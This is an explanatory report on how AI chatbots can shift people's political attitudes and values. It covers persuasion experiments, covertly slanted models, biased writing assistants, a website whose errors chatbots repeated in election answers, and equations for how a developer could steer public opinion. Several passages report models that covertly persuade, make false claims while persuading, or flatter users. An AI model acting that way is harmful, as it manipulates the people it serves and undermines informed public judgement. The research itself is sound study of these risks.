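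OpenAI said it could not replicate the results, and the word limit left little room for a second point of view. The Post also used its own system prompt, so it tested what the models had learned in training, without the instructions that xAI gives Grok on X. In an earlier study by Andrew Hall and colleagues, which used a similar setup, American participants rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. xAI may have changed Grok's behavior on X while leaving much of the model's underlying leaning in place.

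Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably remove its leaning either. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models conflicting national accounts of historical events and found that the models favored some countries' versions. Simple instructions to reduce this bias had only a limited effect. However, Gemini presented both left-leaning and right-leaning positions in more than 90 percent of its answers to the Post's questions, including one about conquering territory for resources. Google says it designed Gemini to give balanced responses, and the results suggest that a determined developer can largely achieve that balance.

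Once someone has measured a leaning in a model, the developer can become responsible for it, even if no one chose it. If a company knows that its model tilts posts about feminism and leaves the tilt in place, it has made a choice about the model's default behavior. The company may have no good alternative, though, because a correction could fail or go too far.

Outsiders can also influence a model's answers by publishing material for it to find. Before the 2026 midterms, Ben Torres Ezrick, a former technology executive, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates for a website called the Ballot Brief. He hoped to attract chatbots as well as human readers. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes a test in which the Washington Post asked six companies' chatbots for a voter guide for an address in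 each of the country's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 75 percent.

The site credited one senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. The site also treated two California candidates named Robert Garcia as one person. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) raises concerns about partisan influence because Ezrick used to be an executive at Rumble, a video service popular with the right. However, the errors the Post listed were careless rather than partisan. Ezrick says he aims for accuracy, but someone who wanted to mislead voters could use the same method.

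Schaul and Duncan report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots made significant errors even though both companies had promoted partnerships with trusted suppliers of election information. Faulty security settings had also kept ChatGPT from using a better source, Ballotpedia, an established guide with a staff of about 90.

A developer can act quickly against an outside source once it notices the problem. About a week after the Post shared its findings with OpenAI, ChatGPT's citation rate for the Ballot Brief had fallen from 22 to 4 percent. Claude, by contrast, relied on voter guides from established nonprofits in the first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. Anthropic did not explain the change.

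## How conversations with AI change what people believe and value

The fourth premise of the steering argument is that using a model changes the user, at least a little. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else, then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the chatbot caused it.

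The experiments cover two kinds of influence. Influence is directed when someone has instructed or trained a model to move people toward a chosen view, whether or not the user knows, and undirected when the model changes people's views without such instruction or training. A developer who wanted to steer the public would use directed influence. Unintended steering would happen through undirected influence, for which the evidence is more limited and the measured effects are mostly smaller.

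### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers told each model which side to argue for, across 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved participants an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

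Conversation seems to make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people about 9 points. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones on controversial American issues. Hackenburg and colleagues' British sample was large enough to detect a three-point difference, which a smaller study could easily miss.

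The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many critics of AI fear most, added less than half a point.

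Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is probably because people have ready answers to familiar arguments but not to twenty specific facts, which they also can't check in nine minutes. Human advocates can use many facts too, but few can immediately recall so many on any given subject. However, the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have contributed.

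The claims also became less reliable. Another AI model checked 466,769 of them and rated 81 percent as accurate. On a subset, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell to 62 percent, from 78 percent under other instructions, probably because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

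The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people's views by 8.6 points. The March 2025 version moved them by 11.8, but a smaller share of its claims were accurate. The two versions were similar in size and differed in the further training OpenAI had given them, which outsiders could not inspect. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. A developer can therefore make its model considerably more persuasive through further training, perhaps while pursuing another goal.

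Groups other than large developers can also make persuasive models. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. They then had a small open-weight model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A political group could do the same, though it would still have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot.

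Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI models could persuade voters before real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential race. The pro-Harris model moved Trump's supporters almost 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points toward Trump, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

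Scientific American reported that the researchers found larger effects among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles than among Americans. *Peer-reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts these shifts at around ten points among voters who opposed the candidate the model argued for. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris.

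Particle.news says the American effect was about four times that of a typical campaign ad. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research made this comparison only indirectly, using ads from older experiments. Its own comparison of models with standard campaign ads also suggests that AI can be a powerful alternative.

These experiments show what a chatbot can do when people have agreed to discuss politics with it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have put them on guard but also means they had agreed to hear its case. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has had no such warning and has not agreed to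 hear a political argument.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained. A nine-point shift would therefore have shrunk to between three and four points, which is still a lot in politics for one short conversation. Science News reports that the American election effects were also weaker after a month but still present.

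### Models with a hidden slant

Instructions to persuade can also be hidden from the user. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, used a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. The researchers didn't mention the slant until the end of the study.

In the first task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce. Most used the model like a search engine, and about four-fifths began by asking what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually support, the odds that a Democrat would move in a more conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal model moved in a more liberal direction. On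 topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model itself moved people of both parties to the left, and the liberal model had no detectable additional effect.

In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, got the model's feedback and could then revise their figures. Democrats who talked to the conservative model took an average of 5.7 percent of the budget away from education and gave veterans 5.5 percent more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model took 6.6 percent away from public safety and added 5 percent to education. Nearly half the participants asked the model's opinion in this task, compared with about 6 percent in the first.

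People can be exposed to a model's slant without talking to it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four public debates. Some pages had an AI summary at the top that stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, policy preferences and intended behavior closer to its position than people who saw none. Google puts its AI Overviews in the same place on real results pages.

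Writing tools can also be slanted. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. The assistant affected the opinions participants expressed in their posts and in a survey afterward. The finding by Tsirtsis and colleagues that models slant the posts they edit may therefore matter for writers as well as their readers.

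Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 participants, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), later retitled *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants again moved toward the assistant's position. The only available figure for the shift, about half a point on a five-point scale, comes from another aggregator summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That summary also reports that the shift occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

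One possible reason suggested wording changes writers' minds is that writing something can lead people to believe it. Rahman and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people who tailored a message to an audience later judged its subject in line with what they had written. People also infer their own attitudes partly from what they have done. If this explains the effect, a writing assistant influences users partly by getting them to make its arguments themselves. It doesn't explain why people who rejected the suggestions were also influenced. Perhaps they read an argument they would not otherwise have considered.

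AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most of Jakesch's participants did not realize that the assistant was biased or was influencing them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that most participants were unaware of the bias. Noticing the bias may not protect people much. In Fisher's experiment, participants who recognized it were swayed as much as those who didn't, although people who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. Because the researchers did not randomize who noticed the bias, those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

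### Models left at their defaults

In each of these experiments, someone had chosen which way the model should push people's views. Developers usually release chatbots without such an instruction, so experiments with ordinary settings are closer to everyday use.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Participants read summaries from Wikipedia or one of three versions by GPT-4o, all factually accurate. They then gave their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

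| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Effect size compared with Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. It lets readers compare studies that use different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means the average reader of the default summary was more liberal than about 56 percent of Wikipedia readers. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

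The default summary had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one, although nobody had asked for a liberal account. But this result is fragile, because Shu and colleagues found no reliable effect of the default summary in any group when they analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. The comparison was also with Wikipedia, so if its articles lean somewhat to the right of the best available account, a more accurate summary would have produced the same shift. The study measured opinions right after reading, so it does not show whether the effect lasts. AlphaGalileo's press release *AI's hidden bias* quotes a suggestion that the modest effects could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts, but the experiment did not test repeated use.

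The same group found in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) that people who read AI summaries of history remembered more facts than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia, even when the AI's account was slanted. A user could therefore become both better informed and more partisan from the same text, and correctly feel that the chatbot had been useful.

Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 British participants research political questions using either a chatbot or an internet search engine. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19), and the researchers used the other two to measure how much answers changed without research. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

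Researching a subject also made people in both groups agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, again by about the same amount. On this evidence, a shift in opinion after using a chatbot may come from learning about the subject, or from the mix of information that is easy to find online, rather than from anything the chatbot's developer did. Researchers who measured opinions only before and after a chatbot conversation would attribute the entire change to the chatbot.

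In a second experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to persuade users or to agree with whatever they already thought. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on beliefs compared with the ordinary model. This seems to contradict the much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which shared two of the same researchers. One possible reason is that the persuasive model argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions may have canceled out on average. Participants were also looking for facts and could ignore advocacy that didn't help. The three chatbots in the main experiment had no reputation for strong political bias, and the researchers say that more biased ones might have larger effects.

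### Moral judgments and value priorities

The steering argument is about values as well as attitudes, such as views on strikes, candidates and the death penalty. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to moral questions. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. The participants spoke aloud, and the chatbots answered in text.

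The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5 and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5. Participants rated the acts again right after the conversations, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

| Cases discussed | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
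| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and grew stronger. Their tests support only the claim that the effects lasted, because the differences between the second and third ratings were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also suggest that AI may have a more lasting influence than other people do, since earlier research found that conformity to a group fades within about three days. But their experiment had no human persuader, so it can't show whether a person arguing the same case would have had less effect.

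The design is also vulnerable to regression to the mean. An extreme rating is often partly accidental, because the person misread the case or was in a bad mood, so the next rating tends to be closer to the middle. The chatbot always pushed people from the extremes toward the middle, where many of their ratings would have drifted anyway. The neutral cases already averaged close to the middle, so the same drift would hardly show in their average. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but having the chatbot argue in a randomly chosen direction would have been a cleaner test.

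Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader.

The title refers to moral values, but a judgment about one manager's conduct is closer to an attitude. A person could become more forgiving of nepotism and still rank fairness above loyalty to family. Rahman and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss the Hong Kong study, and their own experiment measures priorities directly.

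Their 200 participants rated how much they resembled the people in short descriptions, each of which expressed a value such as achievement or tradition. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, because someone who answers "very much like me" to everything hasn't shown which values matter most to them. They then averaged the scores for personal goals and subtracted the average for social ones, so a result of zero means that the two matter equally. Participants gave these ratings after each of three real dilemmas from an online forum, only the second of which involved AI. One dilemma was about a man whose stepfather wanted him to study law rather than accept a sports scholarship.

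All the groups leaned toward social goals before the conversations, but those who talked to a chatbot leaned toward personal goals afterward. Compared with people who only read an AI-written text, the shift was d = 0.51 for ChatGPT, d = 0.46 for Claude and d = 0.37 for Gemini, though the differences between the three were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. When scores were not adjusted for each participant's average rating, concern for others hardly fell.

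These effects are at least two and a half times the size of the effect Shu and colleagues found for default history summaries, even though the chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything. All three chatbots shifted people in the same direction, so switching from one to another would not have avoided the effect. One possible cause is that all three models are biased toward individual ambition, as earlier research on their Western leanings would suggest. Another is that people who discuss a dilemma think about it for longer. The chatbot groups spent about four minutes more on the second task than the readers did, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that extra time from the effect of the conversation.

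By the third dilemma, the remaining differences from the readers (−0.06 to 0.08 points) were indistinguishable from zero. Rahman and colleagues compare the effect to a magnet held near a compass, whose needle swings back once the magnet is gone. A temporary shift can still have permanent results if the person makes a decision while it lasts. The eldest child might sign the contract for the job abroad that evening and return to the old priorities by morning.

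Several differences between the Hong Kong and American experiments could explain why shifts lasted longer in one than in the other. Teng's chatbot argued for a particular verdict, which people can remember and repeat, and participants rated the same cases each time. Rahman's participants met a new dilemma and new questionnaire items at each stage, so repeating an earlier answer could not have made a shift look lasting. The studies also differed in country, age group and length of follow-up. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same people directed and undirected conversations and measuring both their verdicts and their priorities for several weeks.

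### From one conversation to years of use

A chatbot user may have thousands of conversations over several years. The experiments with follow-ups mostly measured how much of the effect of one session remained, and the longest follow-up came about a month later. They don't show whether small effects add up over repeated conversations. Rahman and colleagues suggest that shifts could recur with each use, accumulate, or weaken as people get used to the chatbot. All three possibilities are consistent with the finding that a single shift faded quickly.

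Lasting change in values is possible in principle. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment, before modern chatbots, in which a 30-minute exercise meant to make people care more about others still had a measurable effect four weeks later. The exercise targeted a particular value, and a developer could deliberately do the same. Ordinary chatbot use is less focused but far more frequent. A person's broader priorities usually change over years rather than weeks.

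To test whether chatbots change what people value, a study could randomly assign volunteers to chatbots with different default behavior for a year and measure their value priorities before, during and some months after. It would also need a group that avoided chatbots, AI search summaries and AI writing tools for the whole year. Comparing heavy users with non-users would not settle the question, because heavy users tend to be younger and ambitious people may be more likely to take up chatbots.

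## How small individual shifts can add up across a society

The fifth premise of the steering argument is that small changes in the same direction add up across a population. Researchers can't test this by assigning different chatbots to whole countries, so they use mathematical models instead. These models can show which conditions would lead to a large shift in public values, but they can't establish how far AI will shift them.

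Suppose a daily conversation moves someone's view by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. Suppose also that 40 percent of any shift remains after a month, which is close to what the British experiments on political persuasion found. If the shift fades at a steady rate, about 3 percent of what remains disappears each day. The total stops growing at about 3.3 points, when the daily loss equals the daily gain. That is 33 times the effect of one conversation, but years of further conversations would not increase it. If each shift faded as quickly as the change in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured, almost nothing would accumulate.

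This calculation leaves out family, friends and experience, which also influence people's values. Two mathematical models published in 2026 include some of these influences.

### A developer's values as a constant pull

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, mainly study assistants that learn their values from their users. In an appendix, they add a fixed set of values that the developer chooses. Their simulations use 60 value scales, but one is enough to show how the equations work. In this example, −1 means that family duty always comes first, and +1 means that a person's own career always does.

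| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | The user's position on the scale |
| M | The assistant's picture of the user's values, which guides its advice |
| C | The position the developer wants the assistant to take |
| E | The position that best suits the user's circumstances |
| α | How strongly the assistant draws the user toward M |
| λ | How quickly M adjusts to the user |
| w_const | How strongly the developer's rules draw M toward C |
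| w_learn | How strongly experience draws the user toward E |
| w_soc | How strongly people draw one another together |

The last five are rates. A rate of 0.10, for instance, closes a tenth of the gap in one step of time. At each step, the assistant's picture of the user changes by

λ(V − M) + w_const(C − M).

It stops changing when the two parts balance, at M = (λV + w_const·C)/(λ + w_const). The assistant draws the user toward M with a pull of α(M − V). Substituting the resting value of M turns this into a(C − V), where

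a = α·w_const/(λ + w_const).

So *a* is the strength of the developer's pull on the user. If w_const is zero, the assistant learns only from its user, and *a* is zero too. Such an assistant can delay a change in values, but it eventually matches its user, and its influence disappears once circumstances stop changing. By contrast, a developer's fixed values can permanently keep the user away from the position that suits the circumstances.

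Now take two groups. One has healthy parents and good job offers, so its circumstances favor +1. The other has parents who depend on it, so its circumstances favor −1. Assume that the developer takes the middle position, C = 0. By symmetry the groups end up equally far from the middle, at V and −V, with a gap of 2V between them. The first group comes to rest where the pull of its circumstances equals the combined pull of the developer and the other group:

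w_learn(1 − V) = aV + 2·w_soc·V, so V = w_learn/(w_learn + a + 2·w_soc).

The next table uses w_learn = 0.10, w_soc = 0.02, α = 0.20 and λ = 0.05. These numbers are illustrative.

| w_const | Developer's pull, a | First group's position, V | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The developer more than halves the disagreement between the groups, even though it favors neither. This homogenization has a downside here, because each group now holds values that fit its circumstances less well. Tripling w_const from 0.05 to 0.15 has a smaller effect than introducing it did, since a can never exceed α. Faster personalization weakens the developer's pull. If λ were 0.20 in the middle row, a would fall to 0.04 and V would rise to 0.56.

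### When the developer favors one side

The average of the two groups stays at zero in every row of that table, so the public as a whole has not moved. To represent steering, C has to differ from the position that people's circumstances favor on average. Tomašev and colleagues do not work out this case, so the examples below extend their equations to illustrate it.

When people influence each other equally, social influence drops out of the average, because whatever one person gains another loses. Two pulls remain. The average, V̄, comes to rest where a(C − V̄) + w_learn(E − V̄) = 0, with E now standing for the average pull of circumstances. Rearranged, this is

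V̄ = (a·C + w_learn·E)/(a + w_learn).

The public average is thus a weighted average of the developer's position and the position that circumstances favor. If E = 0, C = 0.5 and the two pulls are equally strong, the average settles at 0.25, halfway between the two positions.

The two groups contribute very unequally to that change. With a = 0.10 and the other rates as before, the group that favored family duty moves from −0.71 to −0.17. The group that already favored careers moves only from 0.71 to 0.67, so a survey of that group alone would show almost no sign of the developer's influence.

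If everyone starts at zero, the average moves halfway to 0.25 in about 15 steps. A step in the equations could be a week or a year, so they can't be used to predict when a shift of this size would appear.

Circumstances may not be independent of AI either, because people increasingly learn about the world through chatbots. Tomašev and colleagues address this in a separate extension. If half of what people learn about their circumstances comes through the assistant, combining the two extensions raises the average from 0.25 to 0.36.

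Society can also change to suit its members' values. As more people put careers first, care homes may multiply and fewer neighbors may be free to help with an aging parent, which makes putting careers first more practical. If E moves halfway from zero to the public average, the average settles at 0.33. If E follows the average completely, it no longer holds the average back, and the average ends up at 0.5, the developer's own position. A weaker pull from the developer only makes this take longer. Complete adjustment is unrealistic, since aging parents need care whatever their children value, but partial adjustment is easy to imagine.

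With several developers, C becomes the average of their positions, weighted by each one's share of use. Three firms that all take the position 0.5 move the public to 0.25, as a monopoly would. If one firm with 70 percent of use takes 0.5 and a rival with 30 percent takes −0.5, the weighted average is 0.20 and the public settles at 0.10. The number of firms matters only if their positions differ, and rival models often lean in the same direction. Opposing firms can also divide the public. If each person used only one firm's assistant and ignored everyone else, the first firm's users would settle at 0.25 and the rival's at −0.25.

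### The difference between co-evolution and steering

So far C has been fixed, but developers revise their models' values. Suppose that C moves toward the public average at rate μ and toward the developer's own aim, D, at rate κ. At each step it changes by

μ(V̄ − C) + κ(D − C).

It comes to rest at C = (μV̄ + κD)/(μ + κ). Putting this into the equation for the public average gives

V̄ = (a·r·D + w_learn·E)/(a·r + w_learn), where r = κ/(μ + κ).

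The fraction r is the developer's own share of control over its model's values. It multiplies the developer's pull, so a developer that mostly follows the public has little independent effect on it. With D = 0.5, E = 0 and a = w_learn = 0.10, the results are:

| How the developer sets its model's values | r | Model's position, C | Public average, V̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows only its own aim (μ = 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
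| It gives both equal weight (κ = μ) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| It mostly follows the public (μ = 9κ) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| It follows only the public (κ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is steering, and the last is co-evolution with no steering. Steering means that the developer mainly sets the direction, so a natural dividing line is κ = μ, although the change there is gradual. Steering also requires enough influence on users to matter, so a developer that ignores the public completely but has almost no influence on its users is not steering them.

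The second row shows a problem with consulting the public late. A poll would put the average at 0.17, although circumstances alone would have left it at zero. A developer that adjusted its model to match the poll would treat part of its own past influence as independent public opinion. Also, μ refers to people's values, and clicks may measure those badly, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed.

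A high μ would not guarantee a good outcome even with perfect polls. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modeled an AI that trains on the public's beliefs and feeds a summary back to it in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting different people's beliefs reliably improves what the public learns across a range of social networks. The AI keeps training on opinions it has just influenced, and it also picks up the dominance of whichever group was already loudest. Some weightings do reliably help if the AI updates more slowly. The model covers factual questions with a right answer, so it applies only loosely to values.

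*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how beliefs can become stuck without any developer choosing them. Users tell an AI what they think, the AI combines their views and repeats them, and users mistake its answers for independent evidence. Trust is measured on a scale where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to become confident of something false if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 on each side are enough.

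People probably trust an AI's summary of a million strangers less than this formula assumes, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. In real ChatGPT conversations, they also found lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after new GPT versions came out. In some cases variety later rose. A drop at a release date could also have other causes, such as an influx of new kinds of users. Still, the work suggests that removing the developer's aim would not make co-evolution safe.

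### Editing the posts that people read

In the DeepMind equations, the assistant talks to each person separately and doesn't alter conversations between people. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead consider an AI tool that edits people's posts before others read them. They adapt a standard model of opinion change by the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people partly keep their original opinions and partly move toward those of their contacts.

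Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Each round has two steps:

edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

reader's new opinion = s × reader's original opinion + (1 − s) × average of the edited posts

Here s is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original opinion, and m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives editing. The neutral point is the opinion the AI leaves unchanged, which can be far from the middle of the scale.

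Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with s = 0.2, m = 0.9 and a neutral point of 0.8. The first edited posts come out at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a tilt of 0.03. Readers' opinions move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They then write slightly more favorable posts, which the AI tilts again. Opinions rise to 0.541, then 0.554, and eventually settle at about 0.586, a total shift nearly three times as large as the first tilt. The posts settle at about 0.607, so the public also looks more favorable than it is.

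In the simplest case, where everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the final shift equals the first tilt multiplied by

(1 − s)/(1 − m(1 − s)).

For the numbers above this is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.86. The result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness, s | Multiplier | Final shift from a tilt of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.55 | 0.197 |
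| 0.2 | 2.86 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.027 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.007 |

When s is above about 0.47, the final shift is smaller than the original tilt. Whether a society amplifies or absorbs an AI's tilt may therefore depend on how firmly people hold their opinions. Social influence also has different effects in the two sets of equations. It cancels out of the average when people exchange their real opinions, but it spreads the tilt when the AI alters the exchange.

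Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million follower connections. They invented the users' starting opinions and levels of stubbornness, but took the editing tilts from their tests of one of Google's Gemma models. When 60 percent of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial tilt. This was the highest value across the settings they tried, so it should not be taken as a forecast. The shift was largest when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the smaller side.

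### Testing the assumptions

Both sets of equations assume that influence is linear, with the pull on people proportional to their distance from the AI's position. This makes steering reversible, because the public returns to where circumstances lead it if the developer's pull drops to zero. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) does not assume linearity. In its equations, a sycophantic chatbot keeps raising users' confidence in a belief, and a network of users can pass a tipping point. Such influence could go unnoticed for years and then be hard to undo.

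AI editing can make people's opinions seem more extreme, rather than drawing everyone toward one neutral point as linear editing implies. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,500 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek produced versions that the writers could then edit. Other people read both versions without knowing which was which, and the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. In an evenly divided society, such exaggerations could cancel out in the average while making each side look more radical to the other. There could also be an overall tilt. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not assume linear editing in their simulations.

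The same experiment supports the assumption that users accept the AI's changes. Writers edited the AI's paragraphs only 23 percent of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred them to their own in 63 percent of cases. In a follow-up, warning writers that AI could make their opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change their behavior.

Tomašev and colleagues assume that everyone has an assistant. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults surveyed report using AI daily. In the earlier example, universal use moves the average to 0.25. If only a quarter of the population used an assistant, and users and non-users had no influence on each other, the average would move to about 0.06. If the two groups mixed so thoroughly that their views became the same, the average would be 0.10, and non-users would have moved as far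 as users.

Who the users are also matters. Social influence cancels out of the average only if it is mutual, and a journalist with a million readers influences far more people than influence the journalist. Tomašev and colleagues show that an AI's effect on a few well-connected people can spread well beyond their share of the population. Their simulations also keep the same people throughout, whereas real societies change partly because young people replace old ones. Someone who grows up with a chatbot may have no earlier values to return to.

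The equations also leave out backlash. *Towards Consensus* (2022), a study of polarization in social networks, notes that connected people always draw closer in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, whereas in real life, meeting a very different opinion may have no effect or may harden the original one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such hardening is not widespread. Among British participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent supported it after a conversation with an AI that argued for it. However, people who accept an argument in a paid experiment might react differently if they learned that a company had designed their everyday assistant to promote it.

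Users who dislike an assistant's values can also stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues assume that the probability of use falls as the gap between the user's values and the assistant's grows, following the formula exp(−5 × gap²). They don't let lower use weaken the assistant's pull, but multiplying the pull by the probability of use gives a rough estimate of the combined influence. It is greatest at a gap of about 0.32 and almost disappears at a gap of 1, so a developer with moderately unusual values could move people more than one with extreme values could. If sycophancy made users 80 percent less sensitive to the gap, the peak would shift to about 0.71, and the developer could move people further.

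### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured some of the quantities in these equations, but mostly over short periods or in small groups.

| Quantity | Existing evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Editing tilt | Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine AI models on 13 topics | Software, not human readers, scored the opinions |
| Stubbornness, s | Experiments with small and medium-sized groups | No estimate for a whole society using AI |
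| Assistant's pull on the user, α | Many experiments with one or a few conversations | Years of ordinary use |
| Pull of experience, w_learn | Follow-ups showing how quickly shifts fade | Fading in an experiment may have other causes |
| Weight of the developer's values, w_const | Tests of models' default answers | How the weight changes as an assistant gets to know its user |
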